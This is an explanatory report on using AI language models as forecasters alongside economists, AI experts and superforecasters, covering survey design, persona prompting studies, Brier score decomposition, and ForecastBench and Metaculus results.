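# AI Models as a Fourth Group of Forecasters Beside Economists, Domain Experts and Superforecasters

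## How comparative forecasting studies work and where AI models would fit

In a comparative forecasting study, researchers survey several groups of people, asking them the same questions about the future, and compare the groups' numbers and reasons. The groups differ in what they know. Economists understand the economy, engineers at AI companies understand the technology, and some people have no special knowledge of either but have a strong forecasting record. Some researchers have started to add AI models as another group. Bright Line Watch, a project in which political scientists track the state of American democracy, did so in its July 2026 survey.

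The AI models in this report are language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. Their developers have usually trained them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Given a question such as whether the US economy will shrink next year, a language model can produce a probability and an argument for it. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (September 2026), forecasting programs that use these models read the news and interpret data much as human forecasters do, only faster and more broadly.

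### Why put the same questions to several groups

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent geopolitical analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, as Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). It was hard to say what made them experts if their views differed so much. Questions with fixed wording and a fixed deadline make such disagreement measurable. Researchers can wait for the deadline to find out who was accurate, or immediately examine where people disagree and why.

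The Brier score is a common measure of accuracy for forecasts of yes-or-no events. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. A forecaster who gave 80% to an event that then happened scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 on that question. If the event had not happened, the score would be (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25.

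Superforecasters are people with a top record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Because of this accuracy, a study may include superforecasters even when they know little about its subject.

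Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 until 2050, which is too late to help a government decide on a retraining program today. Knowing what the experts disagree about can help it now. If they disagree about how fast a technology will improve, better measurements of the technology may help, whereas a disagreement about its economic effects calls for a different kind of evidence.

### An example: the economic effects of AI

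*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is such a study of the American economy. Many of its authors, including Tetlock, work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction. Between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026, they collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The AI experts were 27 people from companies that build or apply advanced models and 25 policy researchers. The superforecasters had either ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, or done very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site.

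The survey took eight hours on average. Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 finished it, and 121 of those met the criteria for inclusion. The team reweighted the economists by experience and region to resemble those invited. The other groups were too small to reweight, so their results may not hold for AI experts or superforecasters in general.

Everyone read the same three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

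- In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews like a good PhD student and handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario it does almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, semi-autonomous laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robot taxis can drive anywhere people can.
- In the rapid scenario AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, compresses years of research into months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory.

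The descriptions cover only what AI systems can do. Respondents were told that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties might delay the use of systems that already existed.

Respondents gave each scenario a probability and then made two kinds of economic forecast. An unconditional forecast is a best estimate that takes everything into account. A conditional forecast assumes that a stated event or scenario happens, such as how fast the economy will grow if AI progress is rapid. Respondents forecast several measures for 2030 and 2050, including growth in GDP (the total output of the economy), the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and the share of wealth owned by the richest tenth of households. On some questions they also gave a low figure, which they thought the result had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high figure, which they thought it had a 10% chance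 of exceeding. They explained their reasoning in writing.

The table shows the average probability each group assigned to the scenarios and each group's median forecasts for growth and labor force participation. Each pair of medians lists the unconditional forecast first and the rapid-scenario forecast second. The growth figures for 2030 and 2050 are annual averages over the preceding five years.

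| Group | Slow / moderate / rapid | GDP growth, 2030 | GDP growth, 2050 | Labor force participation, 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 39% / 47% / 14% | 2.5%; 3.3% | 2.5%; 3.5% | 58.3%; 55.0% |
| AI experts | 38% / 46% / 16% | 2.5%; 3.7% | 3.0%; 5.3% | 60.0%; 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45% / 42% / 13% | 2.5%; 3.7% | 2.5%; 4.0% | 58.2%; 54.6% |
| General public | 41% / 41% / 18% | 2.4%; 3.5% | 2.8%; 4.5% | 60.0%; 57.7% |

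Growth over 2021–2025 averaged about 2.4%, so every group expects the rest of the decade to look much like its first half. Every group also puts more than half its probability on moderate or rapid progress in AI. The conditional forecasts show how both can hold. The median economist expects growth to 2030 of 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighting these by the economists' average probabilities gives 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5, which matches their unconditional forecast, although medians don't have to add up this way. The economists think even very capable AI would add about a percentage point to growth by 2030. They cite the decades it took for electricity and computers to show up in productivity, along with an aging population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

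Forecasts also vary widely within each group, which the medians don't show. For growth around 2050 in the rapid scenario, the middle half of the AI experts' forecasts ranges from 3.1% to 10%, far wider than the gap between their median and the economists'. Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a blog post by a superforecaster who took part, reports a 49% chance of rapid progress and growth of 32% a year between 2030 and 2050. These were answers to equivalent questions in a related survey, because the blogger no longer had a record of the original ones. The blogger also doubts that the AI industry group is representative, since about 2,200 invitations produced 30 participants, and suspects that the employees who had seen the least impact from AI were the ones with time for a long survey. That is a guess, but nothing in the data rules it out.

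It will be years before anyone knows which group was right. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists finding this out as a goal, including whether AI experts' forecasts for 2030 prove more accurate than economists'. A few results will come sooner, because respondents also gave the probability that the US would adopt each of six policies by the end of 2026. Economists' medians ranged from under 1% for a universal basic income to 15% for a large federal AI research program. Questions like these do little to separate good forecasters from bad ones. If a policy isn't adopted, a forecast of 1% has a squared error of 0.0001 and a forecast of 5% has a squared error of 0.0025, both close to the perfect score of 0.

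### What the groups disagree about

Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this claim with the survey's conditional questions and reached the opposite conclusion. They used a variance decomposition, which splits the total spread in a set of forecasts into parts with different causes.

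They first merged the slow and moderate scenarios into one and fitted a probability distribution to each respondent's low, middle and high figures. Now imagine picking a scenario at random according to the group's probabilities, then a forecaster, then a growth rate from that forecaster's distribution for that scenario. The variance of the result is the sum of four terms. Two of them measure uncertainty in the mind of a single forecaster, about the outcome within a scenario and about which scenario will happen. The remaining two measure disagreement between forecasters on the same two matters. These are the shares for three of the questions:

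| Source of variance | Economists, GDP growth 2030 | Economists, labor force participation 2050 | AI experts, labor force participation 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% | 34.0% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% | 61.7% |
| Uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

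Most of the spread in growth forecasts comes from uncertainty. Disagreement about what capable AI would do to the economy accounts for 16.1% of the spread, while disagreement about how likely rapid AI progress is accounts for only 0.3%. The order is the same for superforecasters, AI experts and the public.

In February 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, repeated the survey with a shorter version of the questions. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the original sample, yet the median growth forecast for 2030 was 2.5% in both. This also suggests that beliefs about the pace of progress were not driving the economic forecasts, although it is not a clean test because the two samples contained different people.

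The 0.3% is small partly because the expected effect of rapid progress on growth is small. The method measures disagreement about pace as the variance of the forecasters' probabilities for rapid progress, multiplied by the square of the gap in expected growth between the two scenarios. If economists think rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, then one who gives it a 5% chance and another who gives it 25% differ by only 0.2 points in their growth forecasts as a result. In the paper's worked example, one invented forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens, while another gives it 10% and expects 6%. Both expect between 2% and 2.4% otherwise. Disagreement about pace then makes up 11% of the total variance, and disagreement about effects only 3%. The 0.3% therefore describes a panel in which most people expect modest effects, and doesn't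 necessarily apply to other disagreements about AI.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that each scenario bundles research, coding, robotics and more, so two people who accept the rapid scenario may picture different machines, and the method would count that as a disagreement about economics. Merging the slow and moderate scenarios has a similar effect, because any disagreement over which of the two is more likely also counts toward the within-scenario share. They think the ambiguity matters little, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, with faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Bayesian Investor finds it plausible that differences over 2030 are about the speed of adoption, but thinks the distinction between capability and adoption stops holding after that, because sufficiently capable AI could start and run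 companies itself instead of waiting for existing ones to change. This objection seems right for the 2050 questions, where a forecaster who holds that view can express it only as a very large economic effect.

Respondents also explained their forecasts in writing. The study used a language model to extract the main considerations from these explanations, corrected the list by hand, and used a second model to count how often each consideration occurred. The leading considerations were broadly similar across groups, though emphasis differed somewhat. AI policy researchers mentioned an investment bubble more often than any other group. Superforecasters relied primarily on historical growth trends, which the paper reports were not a top driver for any other group. However, the same analysis lists historical trends among the themes economists mentioned most, which weakens the contrast. The survey's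 interface also displayed past data prominently, and the paper suggests that this may have led all respondents to rely too heavily on history.

### Adding AI models to the comparison

Thinking Aides' *Groupthink*, a blog post about the study, responds to the finding about superforecasters by proposing that AI models be polled too, "not for truth-telling, but as a fourth reasoning style" beside the human ones. The blogger is a linguist who admires the study's rigor but doubts the value of collecting beliefs about the future at all. Extrapolating from past trends looked to the blogger like pattern-matching, which language models are also good at. The models know the vocabulary of economics and the official labor statistics, and the researchers were already using them elsewhere in the project to check whether experts met the entry criteria and to analyze the written reasons.

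The number depends on who else is in the count. AI would be the fourth group beside the economists, the AI experts and the superforecasters, and the fifth if the general public is included. (The paper's abstract already speaks of five human groups, because it counts AI company employees and policy researchers separately.)

The proposal to include AI models fits the part of such a study that looks for disagreement between groups. A group can be informative there without being especially accurate, as the general public is in this study. Researchers could give a model the same background data and scenarios, collect the same percentiles and written reasons, and count the considerations in the same way. Without waiting until 2030, they could then see whether the model's reasons draw on history like the superforecasters', cite the risk of a bubble like the policy researchers', or include something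 that none of the people mentioned. They could also compare how uncertain the forecasts are, for example by checking whether the model's range for growth widens under rapid progress as the economists' does.

Setting accuracy aside may also have been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on an ongoing benchmark by July 2026. Models are also practical because they can answer as many conditional questions as researchers want to ask. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) points out, and prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, seldom offer conditional questions.

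As of early December 2026, the researchers do not appear to have published any model's answers to these questions, and the February repeat polled only people. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the institute tested models on conditional forecasts in general about a year ago, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, seemingly because they did not fully grasp the concept. Experts who spoke to the blog expect gradual improvement but still rate the models below top superforecasters at this task. They are preparing a new test, with results due in a few months. Weakness on conditional questions matters a great deal for a study like this one because the groups' unconditional growth forecasts hardly differ. A model that forecast 2.5% would match the other groups, so any distinctive reasoning would have to show up in its conditional answers.

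## What counts as one AI respondent

In a survey of economists, each respondent is one person, with one education and one memory, who answers all the questions. Language models have no equally obvious unit, because a name like GPT-5.4 refers to a program whose forecasts depend on the text that comes before the question, whether it can search the web, and how randomly it picks its words.

An AI respondent is one fixed combination of model version, prompt, tools and sampling settings. Changing any of these creates a different respondent. The prompt is the text that the model receives with each question, including instructions and background data. The tools are other programs that the model can use, most importantly web search. Sampling settings control how the model picks each word from the possible next words. The main setting is temperature. At zero, the model almost always picks the most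 likely word, and at higher values its answers vary more.

### Version, prompt, tools and settings

Accuracy depends heavily on the model version. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments for automated forecasters. According to *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the biggest difference between entrants in the first four quarters was whether they used a frontier model, one of the most capable available. Simple programs that made a single query to such a model for each question reached the top five.

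A version can also change while its name stays the same. Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, used GPT-5.4 to imitate chief financial officers, and they warn that OpenAI can replace the model behind that name without notice. They therefore give their start date, April 21, 2026. They also repeated the work with Gemma 4, a Google model they ran on a university's computers so that no vendor could alter it, and got very similar results.

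The wording of the prompt usually matters less, but some wordings reduce accuracy. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, using 100 questions. Most of the prompts changed accuracy very little. Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning (starting from an initial probability and updating it with evidence) worsened the Brier score by 0.030. On these questions, that was more than the 0.019 gap between the average scores of the best model (0.208) and the worst (0.227). In a follow-up experiment, a prompt that superforecasters had written worsened the score by 0.023.

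Tools and other software can affect forecasting accuracy as much as the model does. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) cites a Metaculus estimate that a good forecasting system, which combines a language model with software for searching and combining answers, is worth about nine months of progress in the models. A model on its own and the same model inside such a system therefore count as two respondents, and one may forecast much better than the other.

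Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists three forecasting systems that supplied the AI forecasts in the July 2026 survey of American democracy: Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. Each counts as one respondent as long as its makers don't change it between questions. But they did not all answer at the same time. Mantic produced its forecasts on June 16, almost six weeks before the survey of experts closed on July 27, while FutureSearch's forecasts span July 7 to 27. A system that reads the news has different information on different dates, though it is still the same respondent, as a person would be. A study should therefore record the date of each forecast as well as the respondent's settings.

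### Many samples from one respondent

Because models pick their words partly at random, a researcher can put the same question to one AI respondent a thousand times and get a thousand answers, many of them slightly different. Treating these answers as a large panel would be a mistake. Graham and colleagues asked for each forecast three times with an identical prompt, on a scale from 0 to 100. The three answers had an average standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2.2 points, compared with 16.5 for the real financial officers who answered in the same quarter. More repetitions would have given a more precise average for that respondent, much as asking one economist again on different days would, but they would not have added anyone else's opinion.

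The usual formulas for sampling error are misleading here. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) studies the problem for models that stand in for people. Suppose 40% of a school's students can answer a test question, but a model simulating the students gets it right 60% of the time. For *k* simulated answers, an ordinary 95% confidence interval is 0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / *k*). With ten answers, it runs from about 30% to 90%, which is wide but includes the true 40%. With a thousand, it runs from 57% to 63% and misses the true value, because the formula measures how well the sample represents the model rather than the students.

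Their remedy is to take similar questions that people have already answered and find the largest number of simulated answers at which the interval still covers the human result often enough. They interpret this number as how many human respondents the model is equivalent to. The number varied considerably between models and subjects. Their unit of study is a fixed model with a fixed prompting rule, which is close to the definition of an AI respondent above.

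Studies can also err in the opposite direction by comparing one AI respondent with a whole group of people. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *how well can large language models predict the future* objected that the institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares a single model's forecast with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. A crowd's median is usually more accurate than most of its members because their individual errors partly cancel out. The comparison is still informative, since a decision-maker may have to choose between a model and a panel, but it does not show how the model compares with a typical superforecaster. A model that is less accurate than the median might still be more accurate than many of the crowd's members.

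### Contestant, reasoning style or simulated human

Researchers can use an AI respondent in three roles, and the same answers may succeed in one role and fail in another.

A contestant succeeds by having a low error once the outcomes are known. It doesn't have to reason like a person, or have any reasoning that a person could follow. ForecastBench treats models as contestants, and the Forecasting Research Institute found on this test that AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters.

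When models are polled as a fourth reasoning style, a respondent succeeds if its forecasts or reasons differ from those of the human groups, and if the difference persists when researchers repeat or reword the question. It does not have to be right, and even a very accurate respondent would add little if it always agreed with the superforecasters for the same reasons. For example, Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that political scientists rated American democracy at 60 out of 100 in July. Human forecasters on Metaculus expected that rating to fall to 51 by the end of the year, while the AI systems Mantic and FutureSearch each predicted 56. The AI systems also gave a higher probability than the human forecasters did that at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede. Readers can look up the systems' published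 rationales for such differences and judge whether the human forecasters overlooked something.

A simulated human succeeds when it gives the answer a particular person or group would have given, including any mistakes. Graham and colleagues say they are testing whether a model can predict what a financial officer will say, rather than whether it can predict the economy. They want the officer's answer even if it is biased, because officers' expectations are associated with what companies decide. A good simulation would let researchers question simulated executives between the quarterly surveys, or ask how they would react to a recession.

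A perfect simulation of economists adds nothing as a fourth group when the study already includes real economists. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist expected growth of 3.3% by 2030 if AI progress was rapid. A perfect simulation would also produce a median of 3.3%, with the same spread and reasons, so the study would count the economists' views twice. An imperfect simulation would produce different forecasts, but the differences would be errors of imitation, which a reader could easily mistake for an independent view.

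### Models given the profiles of professional forecasters

The usual way to simulate a person is persona prompting, in which the prompt tells the model who to be. Two research teams have applied this to established surveys of economic forecasters, then removed the personas to see what difference they made.

The American survey, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, asks roughly forty forecasters each quarter to predict growth, inflation, unemployment and other series. Its published data are anonymous, but the bank thanks most participants by name. Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, used those names to collect each person's education, job, employer, country of origin and use of social media from public sources. They then told GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, that it was one of these people filling in the survey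 in a given quarter between 1999 and 2023. The prompt included the economic data available at the time and the human panel's median forecasts from the previous quarter.

The simulated forecasts were often close to the real ones. For inflation four quarters ahead, the medians differed by only 0.01 percentage points. The simulated forecasts were also often more accurate. For real GDP four quarters ahead, the simulated median was closer to the outcome than the human median in 63% of the surveys. Outcome leakage may have contributed, since most of those years lie within the model's training data. The greater accuracy is a good result if the model is competing with the human forecasters but a shortcoming if it is simulating them, because a faithful copy would have repeated their errors.

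Removing the profiles made little difference to accuracy. Without them, errors were on average 14% higher for the current quarter and 6% higher for four quarters ahead. Only 5 of the 44 comparisons were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about two. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the profiles meaningfully improve the forecasts, which is a generous reading of these figures. The rest of the prompt mattered far more. When they also removed the economic data and the previous median forecasts, the error for current-quarter GDP was 7.6 times as large as with the full prompt. A claim that GPT-4o mini can match professional forecasters is therefore incomplete unless it describes the prompt, which included the professionals' own recent forecasts.

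In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) ran a larger test on the European Central Bank's equivalent survey. They filtered a public collection of about 370 million invented character descriptions down to 2,368 that concerned monetary policy in Europe and expressed no strong opinions. GPT-4o answered as each of these characters in 50 quarterly rounds from 2013 to 2025, forecasting inflation, core inflation (which leaves out food and energy), GDP growth and unemployment. In each round it also answered 100 times without a character description. Every prompt contained the latest data, the central bank's most recent policy statement and the human panel's previous medians.

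The personas had no detectable effect on accuracy. The average error with and without them differed by 0.01 percentage points (p = 0.31), and the two sets of errors had practically the same distribution. Forecasts also hardly differed among the 2,368 personas. The table shows the standard deviation of the forecasts within a typical round, in percentage points. The long-term forecasts are for about four years ahead.

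| Forecast | Personas, next year | People, next year | Personas, long term | People, long term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflation | 0.041 | 0.243 | 0.009 | 0.210 |
| GDP growth | 0.048 | 0.257 | 0.018 | 0.300 |
| Unemployment | 0.046 | 0.296 | 0.024 | 0.582 |

The personas' forecasts for next year had less than a fifth of the spread of the human forecasts. For the long term, the proportion was about a twentieth. For unemployment, the gap widened because people disagreed more about the long term than about next year, while the personas disagreed less. In a typical round, at least half of the personas gave exactly the same number for next year's inflation.

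The American results on spread are harder to interpret. Hansen and colleagues found that the standard deviations of the human and simulated forecasts differed significantly for most series. But the sign of the difference varied, and they do not say which group's figure they subtracted from the other's. Graham and colleagues write that the plots in that paper show the simulated forecasts as visibly more concentrated than the human ones in most of the quarters and variables shown.

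Part of the uniformity in the European study probably comes from its prompts. If the prompts for all 2,368 personas include the same policy statement and previous medians, the model can easily stay near those medians. Human forecasters can read them too, but they also have their own statistical models and views about how the economy works. Both studies used models from 2024, so newer ones might respond more strongly to a persona.

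Graham and colleagues' study helps with both doubts, because it used a newer model and tested what happens when the prompts contain different information. It covers 6,075 answers from financial officers of public companies, who were asked between 2002 and 2025 how optimistic they were about the American economy. For each answer, GPT-5.4 played the officer of that company on that date, with a profile of the company, access to web search and any earlier answers from the same officer. Within a quarter, the spread of the simulated scores was only 26% of the human spread for officers with no earlier answers, even though the prompts described different companies, and 90% for officers with earlier answers.

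Most of the useful information also came from those earlier answers. In a test on 3,594 of the responses, prompts with the company profile and web search but no earlier answers explained about 10% of the variation between officers. Prompts with only the earlier answers explained 31%, and prompts with everything explained 38%. The simulated panel disagreed almost as much as the real one because the researchers had given it the officers' earlier answers, which already reflected their disagreements. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation would probably get worse if the officers stopped answering surveys.

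### One model as itself, as a superforecaster and as a labor economist

Suppose researchers ask one model the same questions three times, once with no persona, once as "a superforecaster" and once as "a labor economist". By the definition above, these are three AI respondents because the prompts differ, but their answers don't necessarily represent three views.

Schoenegger and colleagues tested a short superforecaster persona and, in a follow-up, a long one. The short persona changed the Brier score by −0.001 and the long one by −0.002, neither distinguishable from zero. With the short persona, the average forecast stayed at 45.3%, but the typical distance from 50% rose from 13.4 to 17.1 percentage points. Because the forecasts became more extreme without becoming more accurate, the persona seems to have changed how firmly the model stated them more than the information behind them.

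Some superforecaster prompts include a forecasting method as well as a persona. The one in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), an experiment in which people made forecasts with a model's help, describes the model as "a seasoned superforecaster with an impressive track record". It then instructs the model to start with how often similar past events turned out a certain way, and to give a range of uncertainty. If a model forecasts differently under this prompt, the cause may be the method, which the researchers could have given without the persona. Schoenegger and colleagues found that telling models to start from such historical frequencies, without a persona, improved accuracy slightly in one of their two analyses.

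None of these studies gave a model the role of labor economist, but the 2,368 European characters come close, and their forecasts were nearly identical. A real labor economist has things the model lacks, such as unpublished data, conversations with employers and years of past mistakes on particular questions. Telling the model "you are a labor economist" supplies none of these and can at most make it draw more heavily on some of what it has already learned.

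A persona could still change the reasons given for a forecast without changing the numbers, which would matter for a study of reasoning styles. The European study collected only numbers. Hansen and colleagues collected 5,268 explanations but did not compare them with any from the real forecasters, and the results depended on how they sorted the explanations by topic. A language model assigned 14% of the explanations to the labor market, while a statistical method based on which words occur together assigned only one. Showing that the labor economist persona mentions jobs more often would require a more reliable way of counting.

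Personas might also matter more for questions like growth in 2050 under rapid AI progress, where there is no recent median to stay close to. Human forecasts on that question vary enormously, and nobody has shown whether a model's forecasts would vary with its persona. Researchers could test this by asking each of the three respondents the same question many times. If the labor economist persona's answers differ from the plain model's by no more than the plain model's answers differ from one another, the persona has added nothing. If they differ by more, the persona has produced a distinct set of forecasts, and the next test depends on what the researchers want it for. To use it as a simulated labor economist, they would need to compare its forecasts with those of real labor economists. If they want it to compete on accuracy, they would need to wait for the outcomes.

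Until such a test shows otherwise, it is best to assume that the three respondents express one view. Counting them as three members of the AI group would give one model three votes in the group's median. Giving the respondents different material to read would be more likely to produce real differences than giving them different job titles. A model given detailed employment records might well forecast labor force participation differently from one without them, even if it was not told that it was a labor economist.

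## Accuracy and calibration against human forecasters

Researchers who compare AI models with human forecasters usually use Brier scores. The Brier score combines calibration, which is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often events happen, and discrimination, which is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. A forecaster can be good at one and poor at the other. Poor calibration is much easier to fix than poor discrimination, so it helps to measure the two separately before comparing overall accuracy.

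### What a Brier score measures

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives many events a 70% chance and about 70% of them happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at 70%. Discrimination is the degree to which a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

Suppose Ann and Ben answer the same 100 questions, and 30 of the events happen. Ann says 30% every time, so her score is (30 × 0.7² + 70 × 0.3²) / 100 = 0.21. Ben says 10% on 60 of the questions, and 6 of those events happen. He says 60% on the other 40, and 24 of those happen. His score is (6 × 0.9² + 54 × 0.1² + 24 × 0.4² + 16 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.15. Both are perfectly calibrated, since events happen as often as they predict at each probability they use. Ben's lower score is better only because he can tell the more likely events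 from the less likely ones.

To split the score in general, sort the questions into groups that received the same probability. Then:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

Miscalibration is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, averaged over all questions. Discrimination is the squared gap between that share and the overall share, averaged the same way. Base-rate uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the overall share of events that happened, so here it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Ben's discrimination is 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.3)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.06, and subtracting it from the base-rate uncertainty gives 0.21 − 0.06 = 0.15.

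Now add Cara and Dan, who sort the questions exactly as Ben does but state different numbers. Cara hedges, and Dan is overconfident.

| Forecaster | Says | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 30% always | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| Ben | 10% or 60% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.150 |
| Cara | 20% or 50% | 0.010 | 0.06 | 0.160 |
| Dan | 0% or 80% | 0.022 | 0.06 | 0.172 |

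Anyone who knows Cara's habit can replace her 20% with 10% and her 50% with 60%, and get Ben's score. This kind of correction wouldn't help Ann, because her answers are all the same.

Base-rate uncertainty depends on the questions, not the forecaster. If only 5 of the 100 events had happened, someone who always said 5% would have scored 0.0475, far better than Ben, even if they couldn't tell which events were more likely. So raw scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. This matters for the best-known comparison of AI systems with superforecasters, because the two groups answered different questions.

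### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) is a continuing test in which developers submit forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. It uses two kinds of yes-or-no question. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and forecasters give one probability for each. Dataset questions, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%, combine a template with a regularly updated data series. Forecasters give up to eight probabilities for each of these, for dates between 7 days and 10 years ahead. In the first round, in 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best model (p < 0.001), but the models of that time, such as GPT-4 Turbo, are now long out of date.

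By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer find a statistically significant difference between superforecasters and several AI systems. For the top system, from Cassi AI, the one-sided p-value was 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

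Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, the first time a named system had done so. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because many concern one-off events. Dataset questions mostly reward looking up a lot of data and working out historical frequencies, which suits language models. On an early leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

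A high p-value can mean that two forecasters are equally good or that the test is too small to tell them apart. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the published data, describes the size of this test. The human result comes from 39 superforecasters who forecast once, on July 21, 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. Because the AI systems answered later questions, the benchmark adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. The superforecasters' raw score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173, with a 95% interval from −0.0354 to −0.0016. Cassi's is −0.0220, with an interval from −0.0403 to −0.0055. The gap between them is about 0.005, but each interval is more than 0.03 wide, so either could be noticeably better than the other.

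The adjustment would be unfair if one side had more of the questions on which it is easier to beat the market. Dominus found that the average forecaster does best relative to the market when the price is near 50%, but correcting for the mix of questions changed the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006, slightly in their favor. The published scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, are more likely to mislead readers because they change as new questions arrive. The superforecasters fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although nobody had changed their forecasts, because the later questions were harder. Only scores from the same date can be compared, and in August Cassi had 76.6 to the superforecasters' 75.6.

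### Metaculus's tournaments

Metaculus has compared AI systems with people more directly, by giving them the same questions at about the same time. In September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in its seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open tournament with hundreds of entrants. It was the first time an AI system had won. According to Hindustan Times, the questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centers. The winning system's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours on it and beat four startups that had raised a combined total of more than $15 million.

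The Cup is weak evidence about the best human forecasters because they may not enter. It also rewards entrants for staying close to the truth the longest, which favors a program that can revise its forecasts day and night. In the newsletter Telling the Future, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen describes such results as more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests. The same writer argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people, but now thinks they are close.

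FutureEval, Metaculus's series of tournaments for automated forecasters ("bots"), includes a stricter comparison. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answer some of the same questions as the bots. The bot team consists of the ten bots that did best on the remaining questions, which prevents Metaculus from picking bots that were merely lucky on the questions used to compare the teams. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. If the event happens, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability), so zero is a tie and a negative score means the professionals did better.

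| Season | Bot team's average score | Significant win for the professionals? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower, in relative terms, than the professionals did, and a score of −1.25 means about 1% lower. The spring result is based on 99 questions, and its 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37 excludes a gap as large as the average in any earlier season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models running a standard prompt would overtake its professionals by mid-2027, but the best forecasting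 systems already perform nearly as well as the professionals.

The best individual forecasters are still human. When Wilson ranked everyone separately, professionals took nine of the top ten places in the spring season and six in the summer, including the top four. So the bots gain more than the professionals do from being combined, at least when the team contains only good bots. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

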